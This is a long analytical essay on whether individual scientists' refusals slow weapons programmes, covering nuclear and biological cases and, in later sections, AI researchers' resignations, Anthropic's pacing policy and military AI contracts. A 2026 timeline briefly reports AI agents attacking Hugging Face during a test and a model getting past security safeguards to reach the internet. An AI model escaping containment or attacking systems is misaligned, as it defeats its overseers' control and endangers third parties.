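Meselson could read published science, sign a petition, visit officials and go back to his laboratory at Harvard. The officials he spoke to wanted a way out of an embarrassment, and ending the programme would not much hurt any powerful part of the armed forces. His government also answered to Congress, and the press could ask about the sheep deaths. Soviet biologists had no such audience. Most did not know how large the programme was, and anyone who described it in public could expect prison. Many learned what the work was only after signing the papers, whereas George could at least decline the job before learning any secrets.

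Fear and secrecy only partly explain why Soviet biologists did not protest, since Sakharov protested about nuclear tests from inside an equally secret programme. But the leadership badly wanted his bombs, and people were already discussing fallout publicly. Biologists could not even mention their weapons to a Soviet leader as a problem for disarmament, because officially the problem did not exist. After Lysenko, a well-funded secret institute with Western equipment and better housing was also one of the few places where a geneticist could do modern work, so its staff had good reason not to look too closely at the story that the Americans were cheating.

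There may have been more reluctance than anyone knows about. The best accounts come from people who left or wrote memoirs, and they had reasons to present themselves as deceived or repentant. We know of Landau's reluctance largely because a KGB report on him became public. If a biologist at Biopreparat worked slowly on purpose, the evidence is probably in a file that nobody outside Russia has read.

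## What studies of many programmes say about individuals and structure

Rotblat left Los Alamos late, alone and in silence, so we cannot learn from his case whether an earlier or more public departure would have made a difference. Researchers have compared many weapons programmes, or spent years among the people who work in one. Some concluded that individuals make little difference, and others that a programme can stall because it lacks a few dozen people.

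### Why governments keep wanting the weapons

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) describes a "security model" in which a government whose rival has nuclear weapons must build its own or rely on an ally's, because it cannot count on any higher authority to protect it. In this model, the spread of the bomb looks like a chain reaction. Once the Americans and the Soviet Union had the bomb, China built its own after American threats in the 1950s, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. If governments reason this way, they will pay for the weapon regardless of who agrees to work on it. One newspaper reviewer went further and blamed the nuclear standoff on the laws of physics. Robischon replied in a letter to the editor, *Specious ‘Nuclear Logic’*, that those laws only describe how things happen, and that physicists still had to design the bombs and politicians had to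 pay for them.

Sagan thinks the security model rests on weak evidence. Leaders have strong reasons to say they acted for the nation's safety, and scholars often start from a decision to build and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it. He offers two other models. In the domestic politics model, laboratories, parts of the armed forces and politicians want the bomb for their own purposes, and foreign threats give them an opportunity to push for it. In the norms model, a state builds or gives up the weapon because that choice symbolizes its identity as a modern nation.

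These alternatives strengthen the structural argument. Even if the threat fades, a laboratory still needs money and a president may still want prestige, and a scientist who resigns does not remove either motive.

However, India, Sagan's main example of domestic politics driving a weapons program, also shows the influence of individuals. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for a bomb. He said India could have one in 18 months and that fifty would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors. Prime Minister Shastri disliked the idea but let him start preparing for a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha died in an air crash in 1966. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and ordered the preparations to stop. After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted the bomb lobbied Indira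 Gandhi, and India exploded a device in May 1974. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test one by 1967 or 1968.

India faced the same Chinese bomb under both men, so Sarabhai probably accounts for some of the delay. But he ran the Commission, and an ordinary physicist with the same opinions could not have stopped anything. His influence ended when he died, because his staff included people who disagreed with him. Sagan admits that the case does not prove his model, since Gandhi never explained her decision. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, concludes that domestic politics and norms depend on security. If that is right, someone in Sarabhai's position can postpone a bomb but will find it hard to prevent one while the threat lasts.

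### How a laboratory settles its recruits' doubts

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, studied the Livermore laboratory in the late 1980s. He had no security clearance, so he lived in the town, went to its churches and interviewed the scientists outside the secret areas. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he reports that they were not the militarists he might have expected, and that some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had come for the physics and the equipment and to escape competition for university posts, and had not thought much about ethics beforehand. Some considered working on nuclear weapons more ethical than working on conventional ones, because armies use conventional weapons all the time.

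Gusterson thinks the laboratory gradually made recruits more comfortable with weapons work. They learned to take for granted that the weapons existed to prevent war, and managers left individuals to deal with any remaining doubts. Because of secrecy, scientists couldn't talk freely with friends and spouses who might have challenged them, and they grew closer to colleagues who accepted the work. A nuclear test was a kind of initiation. A young designer who had correctly predicted an explosion gained standing and came to feel that people could control these weapons.

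Brown, who worked there, gives some support to this account. He writes that the demonstrators at the gates made him and his colleagues think harder about the ethics of their work, and that doing so left them more convinced it was right. Such protests may therefore have helped the laboratory keep its staff.

Gusterson's explanation is hard to test because he mostly interviewed people who had stayed. A laboratory can end up full of untroubled scientists without persuading anybody. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of a laboratory's 100 scientists have moral doubts. Each year a fifth of the doubters and a twentieth of the others leave, and only one in ten of their replacements has doubts. After five years the laboratory has about 16 doubters, and after ten about 8, although nobody has changed their mind. Leaving on moral grounds therefore has a drawback, because the people who remain will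 be less likely to object to the next weapon.

### What else absorbs a refusal

A programme with spare applicants can replace a scientist who refuses to work on it, and professors who left Los Alamos in the exodus of 1946 trained some of those applicants. Dividing the work also makes people easier to replace. When Los Alamos needed a huge calculation in 1944, it gave each member of a group of women with mechanical calculators a single operation, such as adding, multiplying or cubing, so little expertise was lost if one of them left. Secrecy keeps a refusal from spreading, because the people best placed to understand the objection never hear it.

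A government with a second weapons laboratory can turn to it if the first doesn't do what the government wants. The United States founded Livermore in 1952, after Teller and his allies complained that Los Alamos was too slow with the hydrogen bomb. Competition also produced more designs than could be tested. A designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over the others. A scientist who withheld a design for moral reasons would therefore have made room for one of the rejected proposals.

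Laboratories can also tolerate dissent without changing course. In 1987 six congressmen asked Livermore to let Ray Kidder, a staff physicist who criticised the laboratory's opposition to a test ban, study whether existing weapons would stay reliable without tests. The director agreed, and the weapons programme gave Kidder the information he needed while its head supervised a second study of the same question. Brown cites this as proof of the laboratory's openness. The laboratory was unusually open, but the second study also ensured that Congress would hear its own view alongside Kidder's. Opponents of testing still made good use of Kidder's work before Congress suspended tests in 1992.

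### Two insiders who blamed the scientists

Herbert York and Solly Zuckerman thought the pressure for new weapons came largely from the people who designed them. York, who had run Livermore and then all Pentagon research, argued in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that the United States had repeatedly overreacted to the Soviet Union because enthusiastic engineers and contractors exaggerated the threat and then offered a machine to meet it. Zuckerman, who had been the British government's chief scientific adviser, said in a 1980 lecture that the military chiefs usually just passed on what the men in the laboratories wanted.

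Both men relied on memory and had lost arguments to the people they criticised. But some of those people said themselves that they had influence. Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, said that he and Livermore's director had turned President Carter against a complete test ban in 1978. Agnew may have taken too much credit, because the Joint Chiefs also opposed the ban and relations with Moscow were getting worse. Brown replies that what critics call "influence" is only the advice the laboratories are legally required to give. Even so, the scientists decide which possibilities to mention and how hopeful to be about them.

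If York and Zuckerman were right, scientists help to create the demand for weapons rather than just responding passively to money and rivalry. That increases their responsibility as a group, but it does less to show that any one of them could have slowed the arms race. For example, several groups of American engineers had the idea, at about the same time, of putting many separately aimed warheads on one missile, so one of them could have kept quiet without much effect.

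### Skills that a programme can lose

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, found a better reason to think that people are hard to replace. They interviewed American designers and compared how different countries had built their first bombs. The designers said that even the best computer programs left much to judgement, which younger colleagues learned by working beside older ones. One had tried to write a secret textbook of bomb design and given up. A newcomer with the right background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Two interviewees estimated how many good designers the country had in the late 1980s, one at about fifty and the other at about seventy.

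History supports them up to a point. According to the chapter on this research in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and a few younger ones might solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Los Alamos ended up with thousands of staff, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. Livermore's scientists could read the files at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. The Soviet team had Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb and still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

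MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weak points in their argument. Designers who opposed a test ban had an interest in saying that their experience was indispensable, though colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that it mattered. The time each country took to build a bomb includes the time spent producing plutonium or uranium, which was usually the larger job. Almost all the other countries' first tests worked, and a crude weapon might need less skill than the ones these designers made. Livermore also failed partly because it had chosen to try something new. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, takes the sensible middle position that a programme without the right experience will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

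The skill also belongs to a group of senior designers who check each other's work, so a laboratory with fifty of them can lose one and carry on. Fifteen years without new recruits would do much more damage. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of this knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. A young physicist's refusal to join therefore matters more when recruits are scarce, even though she does not yet have the skill.

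### Programmes that failed with their scientists still in place

All seven countries that began trying to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more have tried since 1970. By 2012 only three of them had succeeded, taking seventeen years on average, and Iran's outcome was still undecided. Hymans, who gives these figures in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, blames the later delays and failures on bad management. He thinks scientists work well when they have enough resources, control over their own work and some pride in the project, but that rulers who face few legal or institutional limits tend to interfere and destroy the professional spirit their programmes depend on.

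Hymans tested this with detailed histories of four countries. China succeeded, he argues, largely because General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from Mao's political campaigns. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law did the opposite in Iraq. In Argentina, Juan Perón gave lavish support to a physicist who falsely claimed to have controlled nuclear fusion, which suggests that one bad scientist with a ruler's trust can damage a programme more than a good one who leaves. Yugoslavia came closest to a mass refusal. Many of its nuclear scientists had moved to Western Europe through exchanges meant for peaceful research, so when Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few were left to build it. They had gone for better careers or better science, and probably not to stop a weapon, but their departure had the same effect on the programme as a mass refusal.

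*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that Stalin's government was the kind that should fail under Hymans's theory, yet it ran the second most efficient programme in history. Gaurav Kampani notes that Saddam left his nuclear scientists largely alone until 1987 and they still achieved little, while the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to disprove. Seventeen countries is also a very small sample, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, just when the failures began. Bad management is probably one cause among several.

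His findings still count against the older chemist's argument to George, which assumes that once someone holds a post, its work will get done. A government can force a physicist to show up, but it will have more trouble making him care whether the bomb works. Weapons managers therefore have a selfish motive to let people with objections transfer quietly, because those who remain may work better and finish the bomb sooner.

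Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found similar limits in biology. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the archives of several programmes, including South Africa's and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that secrecy and divided teams do particular harm in this field because living materials are unpredictable and handling them relies heavily on practice. A new Soviet factory needed years to reproduce an anthrax weapon that another site already made, even though it had the instructions and help from experienced staff.

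A *New Scientist* review, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, concluded from the book that the main programmes were notable chiefly for their failures. That depends on what counts as failure, since the American programme, for example, had working weapons when Nixon closed it. Her evidence more strongly supports the claim that such work is slow and fragile than the claim that it does not succeed.

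### Scientists removed by force

Governments have sometimes tried to stop a programme by getting rid of its scientists. In about 1960 Egypt hired West German engineers to build rockets that could reach Israel. After Egypt displayed the first rockets in July 1962, Israeli agents sent letter bombs and threatened the engineers and their families, and one of the programme's suppliers disappeared in Munich. The campaign became a scandal in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested two people for threatening an engineer's daughter. West Germany then drew many of the engineers home with job offers, and most had left Egypt by the mid-1960s. Egypt never made the rockets accurate enough to be useful.

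Losing the Germans hurt the rocket program because Egypt had few engineers of its own to replace them. But the rockets already lacked a reliable guidance system, and Egypt was short of foreign currency. The job offers may have done as much as the bombs to make the Germans leave, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to draw scientists out of weapons work peacefully.

Iran had far more scientists. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins, probably working for Israel, killed four of its nuclear scientists and engineers and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran put Abbasi in charge of its atomic energy organisation, and by the end of 2013 the country had more than twice as many centrifuges for enriching uranium as at the start of 2010. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research, was shot dead. Within days the Iranian parliament voted to step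 up enrichment. During a twelve-day war in June 2025, Israel killed at least fourteen more scientists, including Abbasi.

An Israeli ambassador said afterwards that losing the whole group had set Iran back by years. Independent specialists were more cautious. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who has long followed the programme, expected the deaths to slow it but not end it, because Iran still had the documents and a younger generation of physicists. Nobody can measure the delay from the deaths alone, because Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites in the same war. The effect of the earlier killings is even harder to assess. American intelligence agencies believed Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, so there may have been no bomb project to delay.

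Sudden deaths in ordinary science give a cleaner measure of how much one person matters. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover, though more than nine-tenths of it continued.

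None of this is direct evidence of the effect of a refusal. Assassins choose the people they think most valuable, whereas a scientist who refuses on grounds of conscience may hold any position in the programme. A killing gives the victim no time to train a successor, but it can anger colleagues and stir the national pride that Hymans thinks a programme needs. A scientist who resigns can explain why, and may persuade the colleagues whom an attack would have united. He can also change his mind and return, as many of those who left in 1946 did.

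### When one person's absence should matter

A scientist's absence delays a programme only if other people have to wait for the missing work. As a rough rule, the delay is the time needed to find and train a replacement, minus the time that something else would have held the programme up anyway. If a replacement needs ten months and the uranium is four months late, losing the scientist delays the programme by six months, but if the uranium is a year late, the loss adds no delay. Producing the uranium or plutonium has usually been the slowest part, which may be why so many departures caused no noticeable delay.

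The studies and the cases together suggest five conditions, each of which historians can check.

| Condition | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Few others have the skill, and colleagues cannot cover for it | How long the post stayed empty, and how long the successor took to become useful |
| The programme still lacks a solution that it needs | Whether a design had already worked when the person left |
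| No other team is doing the same job | The tasks and budgets of rival laboratories |
| The government is divided or unsure | Votes, memoranda and spending before the departure |
| The person can change what others do | Later resignations, trouble with recruiting, or officials who mention the objection |

For a refusal to cause delay simply by withdrawing labour, the first three conditions all have to hold. Teller met the first two until early 1951 but not that autumn, when he left Los Alamos and the test still took place on time. Kapitsa failed the third, because Kurchatov was pursuing several methods at once. The last two conditions matter when a scientist works through persuasion or authority, as Sarabhai did, and they can hold even if a dozen people could do his job. (The list does not cover leaks such as Chang's.)

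A programme that met the first three conditions, had no other cause of delay, and still finished on time after the person left would be strong evidence against this list. Historians should look for such cases as carefully as they look for heroic refusals, and before checking when the weapon was ready, they should write down how long a delay they expect.

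## Researchers in artificial intelligence and synthetic biology today

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of artificial intelligence. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about scientists going ahead with whatever is technically sweet, but he had stopped doing so by 2023.

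The excuse is largely true of Hinton's individual inventions. Several researchers had found versions of backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, before he and two colleagues made it famous in 1986. In 2012 he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a margin that convinced the industry, but a Swiss group had already won smaller contests with similar methods. Still, Hinton kept working on neural networks through long periods when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end, and he trained some of the field's leaders. Without him the same discoveries would probably have come some years later, and the delay would have been valuable if people had used it to learn how to control the technology.

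Maurice Chiodo, who teaches ethics to mathematicians at Cambridge, remembers calculating the minimum radius of a nuclear bomb as an undergraduate and finding it strange that nobody discussed the consequences. In his lecture notes, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), he warns students that employers may use Hinton's excuse to pressure them, and he writes in the section's heading that someone else "might (or might not)" do the job.

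People have compared AI with the bomb both to warn of its dangers and to argue for a programme to build it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next year a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first.

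### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities.

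Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. His colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

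Jacob Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some critics attacked his record, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who considers the extinction predictions absurd, defended him against false claims about his career. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that Coxon could testify to what people at the two companies thought, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Coxon gave up money to make his claims, since he left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

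At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

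The 10 per cent is one man's estimate, and nobody can measure the true figure. But it matters for responsibility, because a person who gives such an estimate in public cannot later plead ignorance. Hubinger and Coxon knew roughly the same things but disagreed about whether a person who knows them may keep working there.

### What the companies did next

Coxon's resignation came in the middle of several other events, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

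| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | 1,171 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research |
| Summer | OpenAI's AI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress, and the four biggest AI companies endorse the idea |
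| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models after one gets past security safeguards and reaches the internet |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January |

Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. Neither reason concerned Coxon. The essay's title echoes that of the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to which it links. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four companies, which rarely agree on anything, did so within nine hours. Amodei is unlikely to have conceived the plan and won over his rivals in the four days after a junior colleague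 resigned.

So most of this would probably have happened without Coxon. He may have brought the essay forward by days or weeks, and he certainly enlarged its audience. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But paddo also notes that they wanted different things. Coxon had said a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

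The changes are modest so far. Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as it promised. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step. The postponement to January could matter more, but outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing when the training would otherwise have begun.

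The July statement may have had more influence than the resignation, although its signers, unlike the physicists who signed the Star Wars pledge, kept taking the money and doing the work. They included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, and they made the structural argument about their own employers. They wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so governments should help develop tools for slowing everyone. If that is true, a single resignation will not stop a company, but it may make an agreement between companies more likely.

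Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, does not want AI companies to set the pace of development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown that preserves the ranking. That is a good reason to have someone else check the companies' promises, but it does not make the proposal wrong.

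### Staying to make the work safer

Part of Amodei's case for building AI is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He sets out the rest in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build the systems, and that others, including authoritarian states, will build them anyway. He also argues that a careful company can change how its rivals behave by publishing safety methods for them to copy and by competing for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward.

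This is the older chemist's argument to George, except that George would have done less of the harmful work than his rival. Anthropic has done more of that work than most, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this his main objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks even the best safety practice is still woefully inadequate, and he suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices because it helps them get hired.

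The disagreement depends on how much a careful company speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by competing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the company reduces the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 8 per cent but brings dangerous AI a year closer. If safety researchers could have used that year to reduce the chance to 7 per cent, the world would have been better off without the company. If the company brings the danger only a month closer, it probably does good. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own reasoning, his argument holds only if his company speeds up AI very little. He could reply that OpenAI, Google and others would have reached the same point almost as soon, but nobody has shown how soon.

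The answer may also differ between jobs at the same workplace. Coxon was making models more capable, so the claim that staying makes AI safer was weaker in his case than in Hubinger's, and both may have chosen correctly. But safety researchers cannot treat their work as wholly separate from the race. A model that behaves well is easier to sell, and a respected safety team attracts recruits and reassures governments. The Star Wars office wanted professors' names for similar reasons. Researchers can also drift from their original purpose, as Bethe did when he joined the hydrogen bomb project hoping to prove the weapon impossible and ended up helping to build it.

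Leaving has its own advantages. Coxon could say that he no longer had an interest to protect, and he could give his reasons the same day, whereas Rotblat had to keep quiet about his. On Kutz's account of complicity, it also matters that Coxon stopped taking part in something he thought wrong, whether or not his leaving changed anything. But he lost his access, so if Anthropic breaks its promises next year, Hubinger is much more likely than Coxon to find out.

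Just after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He has since set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He admits that a treaty to slow AI would do far more good than his institute. But if mathematicians reduced the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would still be more than eight million. By the same arithmetic, someone who raises the risk by 0.1 per cent does as much harm, which is a reason to be cautious about joining an AI company.

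### Project Maven without Google

In April 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to develop software that could identify vehicles and people in drone video. The department was collecting video faster than analysts could watch it. Google became a contractor, and its staff learned of this in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract lapse the following year, and then published principles that ruled out using its AI in weapons.

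Few protests by weapons scientists had worked as quickly, but the project went on. Palantir, a data-analysis company that openly sought military work, took a leading role, and other firms supplied parts of it. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Defense Department raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons.

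By then Maven had grown from labelling video into a system for finding and choosing targets. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

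As in George's case, the department was almost certain to find a replacement for Google. The replacement was also keener, so Google's refusal may even have made Maven more effective, though Google had some of the best AI researchers in the world and might have improved the system sooner. There is no sign that the project lost much time. It had put its first software into use before the staff wrote their letter, and several companies could do the work.

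Maven is therefore good evidence that a government can replace a company in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence that it can replace individuals, because the protesters never tried to withhold their skills from the Pentagon altogether. They wanted Google to stay out, and for about seven years the company's published rules kept it out of weapons work.

When many people contribute to a strike, it is also harder to say who is responsible for it. In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) accuses Israel of genocide with the help of AI targeting systems. He argues that such systems divide responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders so that none of them bears full responsibility for the killing, and that states exploit this. He is right that states are tempted to do so, but responsibility for specific tasks is easier to establish. Somebody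 was responsible for keeping the information about the school up to date, and somebody else for deciding how many minutes a person would spend checking each target, and investigators can ask who they were. An engineer who designed the system for speed shares responsibility if she could foresee that nobody would have time to check the targets.

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department

In 2025 Anthropic accepted a military contract worth up to $200 million, as did Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and the armed forces used Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks through Palantir. But Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, demanded that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. He threatened to use a law meant for wartime production to force Anthropic to comply,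 or to declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label intended for companies that a foreign enemy might control.

Amodei replied on 26 February that the company could not in good conscience agree. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company would be labelled a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the classified networks. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. In April Google also agreed to do classified work, shortly after more than 600 of its employees had asked it not to.

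The department replaced Anthropic on paper in an evening, but the order gave the armed forces six months to phase Claude out. Maven was reportedly still running Claude when the bombing of Iran began the next day. Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, it had played in the Minab strike. A supplier that sets limits on two uses is still involved in all the others, and may not be able to find out what they are.

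The department argued, as Brown did for Livermore, that elected governments should decide how to defend the country. This is a serious argument, but the same answer applies, since the government could still buy what it wanted elsewhere, as OpenAI showed that night. Punishing Anthropic in its other business goes further than buying from someone else. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March because they looked like retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order.

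OpenAI's staff had some effect on the terms that replaced Anthropic's. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting the two limits, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added wording against surveilling Americans. The strength of that restriction depends on how the government's own lawyers interpret it.

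### Unions and the power to walk out

Protest became riskier for Google's staff between 2018 and 2024. In 2018 the company was hiring fast and gave way to protesters. In 2024, after a period of layoffs, it dismissed about fifty people following sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with Israel. A union gives objectors more protection than a petition does. In 2025 about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were reported to be seeking union membership, partly because Google had abandoned its promise about weapons. In May 2026 staff there voted to seek recognition for two unions. Their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which is close to what UNESCO recommends. This may be their most useful demand, because British law protects strikes over duties and working conditions more clearly than strikes over an employer's choice of customers.

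AI staff showed their collective power most clearly in November 2023, in a dispute unrelated to conscience. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. No weapons laboratory ever faced a similar threat. The employees had other jobs to go to, and many of them stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed. A walkout to slow the company down would go against that financial interest.

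### Mirror bacteria

Some biologists have stopped work that could lead to a dangerous organism, the mirror bacterium, before anyone could build one. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use only one of them. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, these forms would be reversed. Our immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to check it.

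In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the signers, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. The group did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

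Since then scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to draw the line, and in 2025 a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on mirror cells. They have not settled what to do about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, a chemist in Hangzhou who has made large mirror enzymes, has argued against broad restrictions because he considers the danger remote and the useful research close at hand.

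Restraint is easier with mirror bacteria for practical reasons. Nobody earns money from them, and most of the hoped-for benefits come from molecules that do not require a living cell. An army would gain little from an organism that could kill its own people, which was also an argument against germ weapons in 1969. Few laboratories have the skills to make mirror bacteria, several technical problems remain unsolved, and some of the scientists who would have solved them were among those who warned of the danger. Under these conditions, scientists who refuse to do the work can prevent it from being done.

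The halt on work toward mirror bacteria has not yet been tested. Nobody expected one to exist by 2026, so its absence doesn't show that the halt is working. The work will get cheaper as the tools improve, and a single laboratory that disagrees with the halt could be enough to make one. The scientists who warned about the danger also had to describe it, and Wiener faced the same difficulty with missiles and computers.

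### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

An atomic bomb that destroys a city does what its makers intended, but nobody at an AI company intends a catastrophe, and the same model that might help someone attack a power grid also helps doctors and programmers. Except where they knowingly build targeting systems, AI researchers are therefore not providing a means of killing in the way Forge had in mind. The charge against them is closer to recklessness in Heather Douglas's sense, but Hubinger is plainly doing something about the risk he recognises. His critics have to show that he is doing too little to justify continuing his work, and that depends on how large the risk is, which informed people disagree about enormously.

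If every physicist had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, the world would have lost only a weapon, but if everyone refused to work on AI, some people would die of diseases that it might have helped to cure. Amodei is entitled to take those deaths into account.

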